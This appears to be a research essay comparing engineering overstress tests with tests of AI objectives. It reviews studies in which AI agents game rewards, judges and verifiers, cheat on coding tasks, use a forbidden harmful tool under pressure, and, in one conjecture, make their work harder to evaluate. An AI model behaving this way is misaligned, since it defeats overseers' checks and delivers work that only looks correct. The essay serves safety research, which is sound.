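Wahi also describes a production system in which a program improved a language model's instructions. One revision raised the pass rate on a judge's check of the model's reasoning from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by adopting vocabulary that the judge rewarded, but the system got no better at identifying defects. A developer who had tested the judge only against best-of-n selection might never have seen this effect.

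### Two curves that agree within the test range

Even with the same optimizer in test and service, the developer has to choose the right formula. Suppose test results fit both d(1 − 0.1d) and d(0.9 − 0.144 log d), which are invented curves with the two shapes that Gao and colleagues fitted.

| d | KL in nats | Answers needed for best-of-n | d(1 − 0.1d) | d(0.9 − 0.144 log d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
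| 1 | 1 | About 6 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 4 | About 150 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 9 | About 22,000 | 2.10 | 2.23 |
| 5 | 25 | 2 × 10^11 | 2.50 | 3.34 |
| 10 | 100 | 7 × 10^43 | 0 | 5.68 |

A developer who stopped at d = 2 could not tell the curves apart. At d = 3 they differ by 6 percent, which ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide. At d = 10 the first curve predicts that further optimization has erased all the earlier gains, while the second predicts the best result so far, with its peak at a much larger d.

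A chip engineer can run a chip at its normal voltage and wait, but the developer could settle the question only by optimizing much harder, which the test was meant to make unnecessary.

Gao and colleagues tried several formulas for reinforcement learning. They kept the logarithmic one because it fitted and extrapolated best, although it can't be right for very small amounts of optimization, where its slope becomes infinite. They did not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

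### What later studies confirmed and revised

The logarithmic formula has also worked outside its original setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. The formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic formula.

In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the gold score leveled off after its peak instead of collapsing, even though between 41 and 66 percent of the gain in proxy score was unearned by the end. They credit a KL penalty that kept the language model from drifting too far. Gao and colleagues trained without such a penalty in most of their runs, and found that adding one worked much like stopping early. Together, the results suggest that a plateau partly reflects a limit on the optimizer, so it is weak evidence that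 the reward model would withstand optimization without that limit.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) adds a law for the amount of training data, which the original study lacked. In its mathematical model, the best achievable gain in true quality is proportional to the square root of K or log M, whichever is smaller, where K is the limit on KL and M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. With 300,000 comparisons, this gain stops growing once K reaches about 13 nats, and ten times as much data would raise that point by only 2.3 nats.

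They tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. When the preference labels contained no noise, the formula explained at least 97 percent of the variation in peak quality. With the smallest proxy, however, a formula using log M without the square root did almost exactly as well. The law also limits how much good optimization can do but not how much harm, and an overstress test is meant to measure the harm.

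Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues tried to prove the general shape of the curve. According to their theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), true quality under best-of-n selection either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once as n grows. If this always held, a tester who had seen quality fall and then recover could rule out another fall as n grew further.

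The theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose an answer has a true quality of 1 if its proxy score falls between the 60th and 70th percentiles or in the top 1 percent, and 0 otherwise. The average quality of the highest-scoring answer among n is then 0.7^n − 0.6^n + 1 − 0.99^n. This rises from 0.11 for one answer to 0.16 for three, falls to 0.12 for nine, and then climbs toward 1. The conclusion does hold if true quality changes direction at most once as proxy score increases.

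Even if quality rises and then falls only once, the fall may start very late. Suppose higher proxy scores normally mean better answers, but one answer in a million is an exploit with the highest score of all. Choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers would return the exploit 0.1 percent of the time, and choosing from 60,000 would return it about 6 percent of the time. With 10 million answers, it would be returned almost every time. Quality would collapse just beyond the range in which Gao and colleagues checked their prediction, and the smooth rise before the collapse would have given almost no sign of it.

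The proxy score doesn't show the turning point either. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method that held the proxy score near a chosen threshold during training while the gold score kept changing.

Developers can retrain the reward model between rounds of optimization. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that this narrowed the gap between proxy and gold scores, though by less each time. But at high KL, the two sets of scores still differed in ways that their averages did not show.

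### Sudden drops in true reward

In 2022, Pan and colleagues found much less regular behavior in their experiments with deliberately flawed rewards. They trained agents in an Atari game and in simulations of highway traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, and insulin treatment for diabetes. For each of nine flawed rewards, they compared the true reward with the score the agent had learned to maximize.

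They made the agents more capable, mostly by making the neural network 100 to 10,000 times larger. They also trained the agents for longer, let them choose their actions more precisely, and gave them better information, for example by testing more of the city's population for the virus. More capable agents often earned a lower true reward, and in four of the nine cases it fell sharply at a certain network size.

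In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks merged their cars onto the highway, slightly slowing the traffic already there. Larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, but the passengers on the ramp never reached their destinations.

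Greater capability sometimes helped. In the Atari game, larger networks rewarded for surviving without shooting flew more skillfully, which also improved the true score. Some agents instead found a bug that left the plane motionless at the start of the level, where it survived without shooting.

Most of the bad rewards were strongly correlated with the true reward, even for agents exploiting the difference, so a designer could not have spotted them by checking whether the two usually agreed.

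The cleaning robot with 20 dirt sensors shows how a gradual improvement can produce a sudden drop. When covering a sensor took two minutes, the robot earned more in an hour by cleaning than by covering all 20. Now suppose it slowly gets faster with its hands.

| Minutes to cover one sensor | Points from covering all 20 | Points from cleaning | What a strong optimizer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2,000 | 4,000 | Cleaning |
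| 1.5 | 3,000 | 4,000 | Cleaning |
| 1.1 | 3,800 | 4,000 | Cleaning |
| 0.9 | 4,200 | 4,000 | Covering the sensors |

The floor is perfectly clean in the first three tests and filthy in the fourth. The designers could not predict the fourth result by fitting a curve to the first three, however many times they repeated those tests. Electronics engineers can likewise miss a failure mechanism that is hidden by another.

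Extrapolating from a smooth trend can also mislead. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) models the effort needed to keep a risk below a fixed level as a power of model size, N. If several causes contribute, each with its own power law, a fit to small models underestimates how fast the total will grow. For example, an effort of 100√N + N^1.5 grows roughly as √N when N is near 1, in direct proportion to N when N is near 100, and almost as N^1.5 when N reaches 10,000.

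### Whether anything gives warning

Pan and colleagues proposed catching such changes by looking for unusual behavior. A detector compares a new agent's choices with those of a smaller agent that people have checked and trust. The researchers measured how often the detector rated a random harmful agent as more unusual than a random acceptable one. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

On the COVID-19 task, a detector based on the average difference in choices scored 45 percent, worse than guessing, while one based on the range of differences scored 88 percent. Every detector fell below 60 percent on at least one task. A developer would have to know which detector suited a new objective before seeing the exploit. A detector also works only on an agent that already exists, so it can keep a harmful agent out of service but can't predict what a stronger one will do. If the developer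 trains against the detector, it becomes another proxy that the agent can exploit.

The jump may instead come from the measurement. If the probability of an exploit starts at one in a million and rises tenfold with each new model, a developer who runs 100 trials on each model will probably see nothing from the first four, perhaps one exploit from the fifth and about ten from the sixth. The rise is steady on a logarithmic scale, and the developer could have seen it by estimating small probabilities directly, as Jones and colleagues did for harmful answers. The points available to the cleaning robot from covering the sensors also rose steadily before it changed its behavior. Its designers could have tracked those points, but only if they had already thought of that exploit.

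*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, says that a capability can appear suddenly while the mechanism behind it develops slowly. The review still concludes that testing a model's behavior partway through training gives limited assurance about the finished model.

There is little evidence that such signals appear early enough to forecast failure. In the coding tasks of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), researchers questioned models directly to measure how well they understood the flaws in the program that scored them. A model with 1.5 billion parameters had little such understanding and cheated in 8 percent of cases. In larger models, understanding and cheating appeared together past the same size threshold, so the understanding explained the cheating but gave no advance warning of it.

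### Exploit rates in language-model agents

Recent studies of language models that write code and use tools disagree about whether reward hacking rises or falls as models become more capable. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5, the best performer, cheated 54 percent of the time on one set of tasks. But newer and more capable Claude models cheated less than an older one. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that hacking became less common as models grew from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, though the largest model still hacked in 11.9 percent of cases under the better of the paper's reward designs. In *SpecBench*, stronger programming agents were also more likely to build what the specification intended.

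These results are easier to reconcile if more capable models are better both at doing a task honestly and at finding a way around it. The tasks in *ImpossibleBench* can't be done honestly, so a model can raise its score only by finding a way around them, whereas stronger models can do the tasks in *SpecBench* honestly.

An experiment in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) supports this explanation. During reinforcement learning, models stopped hacking for a while and solved problems honestly, then often went back to hacking. When the researchers made the problems easier, one model never went back. When they limited how many correct solutions could count toward each training step, hacking returned sooner, and tighter limits made it return sooner still. A developer who tested such a model during its honest period could have concluded that the objective was safe.

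Making a task harder can also cause a jump in cheating. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, agents worked through chains of up to seven linked steps. They rarely cheated on the shortest chains, cheated moderately often on chains of up to four steps, and much more often on chains of five. The rate leveled off for longer chains. The fifth step lengthened the chain but also added a new kind of difficulty, because it was the first that the benchmark scored by criteria the agents couldn't check themselves, such as performance on hidden data.

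Even a single agent can change abruptly. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted exploits in text-based games and let each agent play many games in a row with memory of the earlier ones. Agents often needed several games, including both wins and losses, to discover an exploit, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. A test that ended after the first few games would have recorded a low exploit rate for agents that went on to cheat in nearly every game.

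## An AI agent's own verifier, tested far above its usual weight

Making an exploit more rewarding doesn't necessarily help an agent find it. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, gave one part of an agent's objective hundreds of times its usual weight. The agent never adopted the exploit they had predicted, although it could often carry it out when told to.

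### A verifier that checks the agent's reasons

The agent is a language model that designs machine-learning pipelines. Each pipeline consists of a set of input features (the columns of data a model may use), a type of model and its settings. The agent also explains each design, for example by claiming that an applicant's age helps predict whether they will repay a loan.

A program splits the explanation into separate claims, and a verifier tests them by negating them. To test the claim about age, the verifier removes that feature, retrains the model and measures how far accuracy drops. The score is the average drop:

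verifier score = sum of the accuracy drops ÷ number of claims

A claim whose negation doesn't change accuracy adds nothing to the sum but still counts in the number of claims, so the agent could raise its score by leaving such claims out. Suppose it makes eight claims, and negating two of them lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points each, while negating the other six has no effect. The score is 1 point. If the agent leaves out those six, the score rises to 4 points, although the pipeline is the same and the explanation is less complete.

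### The pressure ratio

The agent searches for pipelines that maximize accuracy plus a weight times the verifier score. To measure how much the verifier could influence this search, Lee and colleagues define the pressure ratio, ρ:

ρ = average of (weight × verifier score) ÷ standard deviation of accuracy

Both quantities are calculated over all the pipelines proposed in a run. Suppose accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.04 and the verifier score averages 0.03. With a weight of 0.1, the verifier contributes 0.003, so ρ is 0.075 and accuracy determines the result of almost every comparison. With a weight of 20, the verifier contributes 0.6 and ρ is 15.

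In the team's earlier runs of its own agent, ρ was only 0.007 to 0.089. The agent had almost no reason to game the verifier, so the absence of gaming in those runs was not evidence that the verifier could withstand it. The nominal weight overstated the actual weight, because another rule reduced it when accuracy was low. On one dataset the nominal weight was 0.1, but the actual weight averaged 0.03. An engineer would similarly measure the force on a wing instead of relying on the setting of the machine that applies it.

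If every pipeline earned the same verifier score, the ratio ρ could be very large without changing which pipeline ranked first. It can also be high simply because accuracy barely varies, which partly explains the largest value in the experiment. Lee and colleagues therefore also checked how often the verifier changed the agent's final choice. In the original configuration it did so in 5 of 18 runs, but only to break ties between equally accurate pipelines.

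### Raising the weight

The experiment used six datasets, one language model (Solar Pro 3) and three random seeds, which are starting points for the random parts of a run. The team made 180 runs in total. The first 90 used weights from 0 to 20, and 18 used the original configuration. Another 36 tested the effect of instructions, and 36 tested access to the verifier. The team then repeated the first 90 runs with another search algorithm and about twice as many proposals per run.

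| Dataset | Original ρ | ρ at weight 20 | Claims at weight 0 | Claims at weight 20 | Change when told to cut claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit applicants | 0.012 | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.0 | −18% |
| Breast cancer recurrence | 0.010 | 5.0 | 9.9 | 10.0 | −2% |
| Madelon (synthetic data) | 0.089 | 41.7 | 20.3 | 21.0 | −27% |
| Product descriptions | 0.007 | 10.4 | 10.9 | 10.6 | 0% |
| Butterfly photographs | 0.010 | 11.6 | 13.5 | 14.2 | −35% |
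| Electricity prices | 0.028 | 63.7 | 9.1 | 8.7 | −34% |

The heavier weights did affect decisions. At a weight of 20, the verifier changed the final choice in 72 percent of runs, in one case lowering accuracy by 19 percentage points. But the number of claims did not fall significantly on any dataset, and the repeated runs gave the same result. Each set had only 15 runs per dataset, so the statistical tests could have detected only a large trend.

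The last column comes from a capability control, which tested whether the agent could produce the exploit. The researchers explained the scoring rule to the agent and told it to make fewer claims while preserving accuracy. It made 18 to 35 percent fewer claims on four of the six datasets. Two sets of runs with identical settings differed by up to 11.4 percent, so the 18 percent reduction is less certain than the other three. The instruction had little effect on the other two datasets, and the control was inconclusive there.

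### Why the search did not find the exploit

Lee and colleagues call the absence of claim-cutting "largely structural", because it probably resulted more from the design of the search than from any strength of the verifier. The agent made at most 38 proposals in a run, and after each one it received the proposal's accuracy and verifier score but not its number of claims. The search algorithm chose among types of pipeline, so it could not choose to write a shorter explanation.

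To find the exploit, the language model would have had to notice by itself, from a few dozen examples, that shorter lists scored higher. Cutting one useless claim from a list of 11 raises the score by only 10 percent, and differences between pipelines could easily hide so small a gain.

It isn't clear that cutting claims would have raised the verifier score, though the researchers had made that score more valuable. The formula above is a simplification, and the working verifier often tests several feature claims together, in which case removing one may not change the score. On the four datasets where instructed agents made fewer claims, the verifier score on new data rose on two and fell on two, mostly by amounts small enough to be random variation. The researchers did not delete claims while keeping the pipeline fixed, which would have shown directly how much the exploit could raise the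 score.

### When the agent could query the verifier

In another part of the experiment, some agents could test features before submitting a pipeline by removing a feature and seeing how far accuracy fell, up to four times per proposal. An agent might use these tests to choose better features, or it might just keep the claims that passed and leave out the rest. Lee and colleagues decided in advance that fewer claims and a higher pass rate would suggest that agents were filtering their claims.

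The number of claims fell and the pass rate rose on four of the six datasets, but none clearly showed both changes. Only two of the changes were larger than the difference between identical runs. On Madelon, the average number of claims fell from 25.6 to 14.8, while the pass rate barely moved. The other was on the credit data, where the pass rate rose from 40 to 50 percent with little change in the number of claims.

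The verifier score on new data also fell on three datasets. On the credit data it fell from 0.034 to 0.016 while the pass rate rose, so a developer who tracked only the pass rate would have seen an improvement. Lee and colleagues warn that their scoring rules may explain part of the decline. For a pipeline with 10 or fewer features, the verifier caps each drop at 0.02, so the average can't exceed 0.02.

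On the credit data, this cap applied to every winning pipeline from agents that could query the verifier and to none from agents that couldn't. The agents that could query it would therefore have scored below 0.034 however accurate their explanations were. The cap also applied to two of the three winning pipelines on Madelon. It did not apply to the product descriptions, where the score fell from 0.069 to 0.024, but results there varied widely between runs. The experiment gives a plausible reason to worry about agents that can query their verifier, but only weak evidence that querying it made their explanations worse.

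### Incentive and skill

A load on an objective consists of the incentive to use an exploit and the skill to find it and carry it out. A higher voltage strains an insulator directly, but a larger reward strains a scoring rule only if the optimizer can find a way to collect it. Even if the cleaning robot's designers offered a million points for every minute its dirt sensor was covered, a robot without an arm couldn't cover it. Lee and colleagues increased the incentive by a factor of more than 400 on every dataset, but they strengthened the search only by doubling the number of proposals.

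Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, varied the two parts separately. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with a second model as the judge. Judges of this kind sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:". These answers take no skill to write, but reinforcement learning can reward one only if the model happens to produce it.

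Before this training, the researchers taught the model to give 14 kinds of worthless answer at different rates. They then measured how often the model gave each kind and how often each judge accepted it. They multiplied these two rates together, then by the 256 answers in each training step, to get the expected number of rewarded exploits per step, which they call exposure. If the model gives one kind of answer 4 percent of the time and the judge accepts it half the time, its exposure is about 5. Exposure is only about 1 for a kind that the judge accepts 90 percent of the time but the model gives 0.5 percent of the time.

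The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of 36 main runs. In all 12, the first exploit was the one with the highest exposure. Only 6 of these first exploits were also the ones the judge accepted most often, and only 2 were the ones the model initially gave most often. A developer who examined only the judge's errors would therefore have predicted the wrong exploit in 6 of the 12 runs.

The researchers also trained the model without first teaching it any worthless answers. In three such runs against the most easily fooled judge, no exploit took hold in 300 steps. The original model had given worthless answers of these kinds 19 times in 174,760 attempts. Even if a judge accepted them all, the model would earn about 0.03 rewards per step. In the other runs, an exploit took hold only after at least 234 such rewards, which would take more than 8,000 steps at that rate. The judge was just as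 flawed in these runs, but the model almost never tried the answers that would have revealed the flaws.

Exposure did not predict which exploit would dominate later. In several runs, another worthless answer that the judge accepted more often overtook the first.

### When a larger incentive makes a difference

An incentive can matter a great deal when an agent already has an exploit available. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents two simulated tools for a task, a safe one that always returned an error and a harmful one that worked but was forbidden. Messages then put increasing pressure on the agents, for example by shortening a deadline or threatening to replace them. Averaged over 12 models, agents used the harmful tool in 18.6 percent of scenarios without pressure and in 46.9 percent by the end of the messages. Agents under pressure also had many more turns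 in which to use the harmful tool, so the messages may not account for the whole increase.

Pressure made much less difference where agents had to find the exploit themselves. In the text games of *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, telling agents that their existence depended on winning had little effect on how often they cheated, and two models cheated less. Cheating fell steadily as the answer file was hidden more deeply. Two other models always read the file when the instructions gave its location, and never when they had to look for it. Some agents may have taken the instructions as permission to read the file, so this result might not reflect skill alone.

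It is hard to change an agent's skill without also changing its inclination to cheat. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The later models exploited flawed tasks 32 to 170 percent more often. Some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the more complicated tasks to cheat, so part of the increase came from skill. But the training may also have rewarded similar cheating and made the later models more inclined to try it.

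### What a capability control can show

Drug trials face a similar problem when a new drug performs no differently from an established one. Both drugs may work, or the trial may have been unable to detect a difference. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) accepts such a result as evidence that the new drug works only if the trial could have distinguished an effective treatment from an ineffective one.

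A capability control applies the same principle to a search for exploits. If an agent can't produce an exploit even when told to, the developer learns nothing about the objective from its failure to do so under a heavy incentive. If it can, as on four of the datasets in the verifier experiment, the developer knows that the agent was able to produce the exploit, and that either the search failed to find it or the incentive to use it was too weak. The control can't show whether a better search would have found it. It also can't show whether knowing the scoring rule would have been enough, because the instructions both explained the rule and asked for fewer claims.

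A developer can check the search itself by planting a known exploit and seeing whether the optimizer finds it. Lyu and colleagues did this with a judge built to accept any answer that lacked the required box around the final result. Their model began to exploit this flaw after 150 training steps. If it had not, its failure to find other flaws would have been very little evidence that there were none.

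The planted exploit should be about as hard to find as the exploits the developer is worried about. A model can leave out a box by accident, so a search that finds this flaw might still miss an exploit that takes several deliberate steps. A developer could plant exploits of increasing difficulty and record the hardest one the search finds, but would still have to judge whether an unknown exploit is harder to find than those.

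## Which conditions of overstress testing hold for AI objectives

Engineers can trust an overload test of a wing because the test meets five conditions. They can measure the load in a unit, apply more of it than the wing will meet in service, and expect the wing to break in the same way at both levels. No one chooses the load in service to exploit the wing's weakest point, and the wing does not bend differently because someone is testing it. Most of the other cases lacked at least one of these conditions, and a test of an objective meant for a future AI system may lack all five.

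| Case | Load has a unit | Test can exceed service load | Same failure mechanism | Load does not seek weak points | Item behaves as in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft wings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comet cabin | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Electronics | Yes | Yes | Often | Yes | Usually |
| Safes and ciphers | Partly | Safes only | Until someone finds a new method | No | Yes |
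| Aircraft and car software | Yes | Yes | If the test covers it | Yes | Mostly |
| Many more trials of a model | Yes | Rarely | For similar queries | For ordinary users | Mostly |
| Reward models | Partly | No | Not always | No | Yes |
| An agent's verifier | For incentive only | For incentive only | Unknown | No | Probably |
| A future system's objective | No | No | No | No | Not reliably |

The Comet's cabin has two "no" entries. The first is there because de Havilland's overload tested the cabin against bursting, but the aircraft in service failed from fatigue. The second is there because the same overload strengthened the test section. The row for wings covers only a single heavy load, since fatigue needs a separate test.

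A developer who only wants to find exploits does not need most of these conditions, because an exploit is real even if nobody can say how strong the search was. The conditions matter when a search finds nothing and the developer wants to conclude that the objective is safe.

### A unit for search strength

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. This would give them something close to a unit. A language model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the whole text, so lower values mean better predictions. Researchers measure it after pretraining,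 the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text, and also call it pretraining loss.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the three models typically gave the right token a probability of 37, 40 and 47 percent. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity between 0.68 and 0.70, which corresponds to a probability of about 50 percent. He proposed that companies agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

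On such a scale, a developer could report that an objective had survived a search by a model at 0.76 and approve it for models at 0.80, much as an engineer rates a crane cradle. But the rating would mean little unless the developer also knew what models at each level can do. Pachocki says he doesn't know which abilities will appear near 0.69 (quoted in Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, that nobody had predicted where any capability would fall on this scale. Nobody can calculate from a model's perplexity which exploits it will find, whereas an engineer can calculate the stress in each part of a wing from the load on it.

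Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objected to using it alone as a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 sets out the three objections in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

Kaplan's first objection is that pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns afterward, mainly through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, whose losses were also about equal, and attributes much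 of the 22-point gain to reinforcement learning.

This omission is especially serious for tests of objectives because perplexity describes the model before reinforcement learning, the stage that puts a scoring rule under load. Ivanov estimates how much perplexity leaves out in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as the best such models improved overall, with a margin of error from 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

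Kaplan also objected that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening its model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives zero probability to any text that contains a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. A developer reporting an overstress test would instead have an incentive to make the search look stronger than it was, and could do that by training the model on text like the text used to measure it.

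Even honestly reported figures need adjusting before comparison. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, and for each model the negative logarithms of the token probabilities add up to 12. If one company's software splits the sentence into 15 tokens and the other's splits it into 20, the averages per token are 0.80 and 0.60. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead is one fairly easy fix.

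The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behavior. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures would describe a search better than perplexity does, but they would still be averages over many tasks, and an exploit may depend on one skill. For example, two cleaning robots could have the same overall score even if only one had learned to open the cupboard where the cloths are.

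### Testing below the service load

A wing that holds 150 tonnes in a test will hold 100 in flight, though one that fails at 150 might still hold 100. A developer testing an objective for a future system has to reason in the other direction, like an engineer who has tested a wing at 100 tonnes and wants to approve it for 150. A failure at 100 tonnes would rule the wing out, but a pass would not show that it can hold 150.

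| Result | Wing tested above its service load | Objective tested below its service load |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The wing should hold in service | A stronger search may still find an exploit |
| Failure | The wing may still be strong enough for service | A stronger search could probably find the same exploit |

A failed test of an objective is therefore good evidence that the stronger system will cheat, but not proof, because that system may be able to earn an even higher score honestly.

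A passed test is harder to use, because the stronger optimizer that could confirm it doesn't exist yet. Developers can partly make up for this by giving the model used in the test advantages that the later system will lack, such as access to the scoring code, a list of past exploits, extra tools or a thousand times as many attempts. A model with all of these may find exploits that a somewhat stronger model without them would miss. This approach works best against exploits that need persistence or inside knowledge, and is less useful against those that need a new idea, like the one that broke the SIKE scheme after years of ordinary attacks.

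### New tools and new failures

A later system will probably have tools that the tested one lacked. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) argue that each added tool leaves more of a system's work unevaluated. They draw on economists' finding that workers with several duties shift their effort toward the ones their employer can measure. In their account, AI systems likewise divide limited effort among many qualities of their work, and the evaluation covers only some of them.

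In the model, an agent gives each measured quality a weight of λr + (1 − λ)w and each unmeasured one a weight of (1 − λ)w. Here w is how much the designers value the quality, r is how much the scoring rule rewards it, and λ is how much the score, rather than the designers' wishes, drives the agent's behavior.

Suppose the cleaning robot's designers care equally about a clean floor and unscratched furniture, but measure only the floor. With w and r equal to 1 and λ equal to 0.8, the floor gets a weight of 1 and the furniture a weight of 0.2. If each quality rises with the square root of the effort spent on it, the robot spends 96 percent of its effort on the floor and 4 percent on protecting the furniture. The designers wanted an even split, and the robot's split is worth about 17 percent less to them than that.

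Each new tool adds at least one quality to check, namely whether the agent uses the tool correctly. Pairs of tools add more, such as whether one tool's output is suitable input for the other. Wang and Huang put the number of qualities for T tools at no less than T + αT(T − 1)/2, where α is the share of pairs that affect each other. The table assumes that α is 0.5 and that developers add one check per tool.

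| Tools | Qualities that matter | Checks | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 20 | 115 | 20 | 17% |
| 100 | 2,575 | 100 | 4% |

Wang and Huang prove that the share of qualities covered by evaluation falls toward zero as the number of tools grows, if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of that number. The decline is plausible, but its size depends on counting every quality equally. If most of the 2,575 qualities hardly matter, 100 well-chosen checks could protect most of the value.

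A single overall score could solve the problem if it rose and fell exactly with what the designers valued, because maximizing it would then produce the best possible work. So they go too far when they also claim that one number carries too little information about thousands of qualities to solve it. In practice, though, nobody knows how to write such a score. Their proof covers evaluations that measure some qualities and ignore others, as most real ones do.

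The paper suggests a test that developers could run now. They would give the same model a small set of tools, then larger sets, and measure qualities that the score leaves out. If those qualities got steadily worse, the trend would be some evidence about a system with even more tools. It would be little evidence about a tool that works differently from all the others.

Wang and Huang also conjecture that, past some level of capability, an agent will spend part of its effort making its work harder to evaluate. Below that level, this wouldn't be worthwhile for the agent, so tests on weaker agents would not show it. They give a partial argument and say they have not proved the conjecture.

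Developers can't always list in advance the actions open to a system, even in an environment they built themselves. Dharna and colleagues describe learning systems that broke the intended limits of their training environments in ways their developers had thought impossible. They also recount how, over 40 days of practice, the Go program AlphaGo Zero rediscovered opening patterns that human players had refined over centuries, then dropped some of them for patterns of its own. A tester who stopped watching partway through would have reported only the familiar openings. The new openings were welcome, but a search that finds new strategies can just as easily find new exploits.

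### A load that seeks the weak point

Suppose an AI system can choose among a million plans, and ten of them are exploits. A tester who picks n plans independently at random has a 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ chance of picking at least one exploit.

| Random trials | Chance of finding an exploit |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 95% |

If ten of a million possible plans exploit flaws in the scoring rule, and those ten score higher than every legitimate plan, a search that ranks all the plans by score finds the exploits immediately. With the same scoring rule, a system that chose plans at random in service would use an exploit about once in 100,000 tasks, which might be acceptable, but a system that always chose the highest-scoring plan would use one every time.

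Real searches fall between these extremes. Suppose a learning program can't rank all the plans but can narrow them down to 10,000 promising ones, including all ten exploits. Trying 1,000 of those at random would find an exploit about 65 percent of the time, slightly better than a hundred times as many trials without the program. But if the exploits look unpromising at first, as an errand to the cloth cupboard might, the program could leave them off its list, and more trials from that list would never find them.

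The tester can use the same power. If a tester removed all ten exploits, ranked the remaining plans again and found an honest one at the top, they would know that no remaining exploit scored higher. Random trials could never establish this as firmly. But the result would apply only to those plans. If a new tool later added 100,000 more, including an exploit that outscored everything else, even a perfect ranking of the original million could not have found it.

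Arbital's *AI safety mindset* builds a general argument on this difference. Arbital is a website where Yudkowsky set out much of his thinking about AI. A bridge engineer needs to find one design that stands up, while a cipher designer needs a design that defeats every attack an opponent can think of. Surviving the attacks tried so far is only probabilistic evidence that a cipher will survive the rest. According to Arbital, AI designers are closer to the cipher designer's position, even if their system isn't hostile to anyone, because when they say that an objective will produce a certain result, they implicitly claim that every other possible result scores lower.

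For example, Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, suggested that an AI rewarded for getting better at compressing what it senses would be driven to do science and make art. Both reveal patterns that make the world easier to summarize. But the AI could get far more reward by building devices that encrypt an endless stream of zeros and then reveal the key, since data that looked random would suddenly compress to almost nothing. Arbital suggests that Schmidhuber may have been reluctant to look for something that would bring more reward than the activities he admired.

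Yudkowsky's omnipotence test, also from Arbital, applies the highest possible load. The designer imagines that the AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome, then asks whether the result would be bad. If so, only the AI's weakness was keeping people safe. The designer needs no unit for search strength and no forecast of future tools, because the test limits neither.

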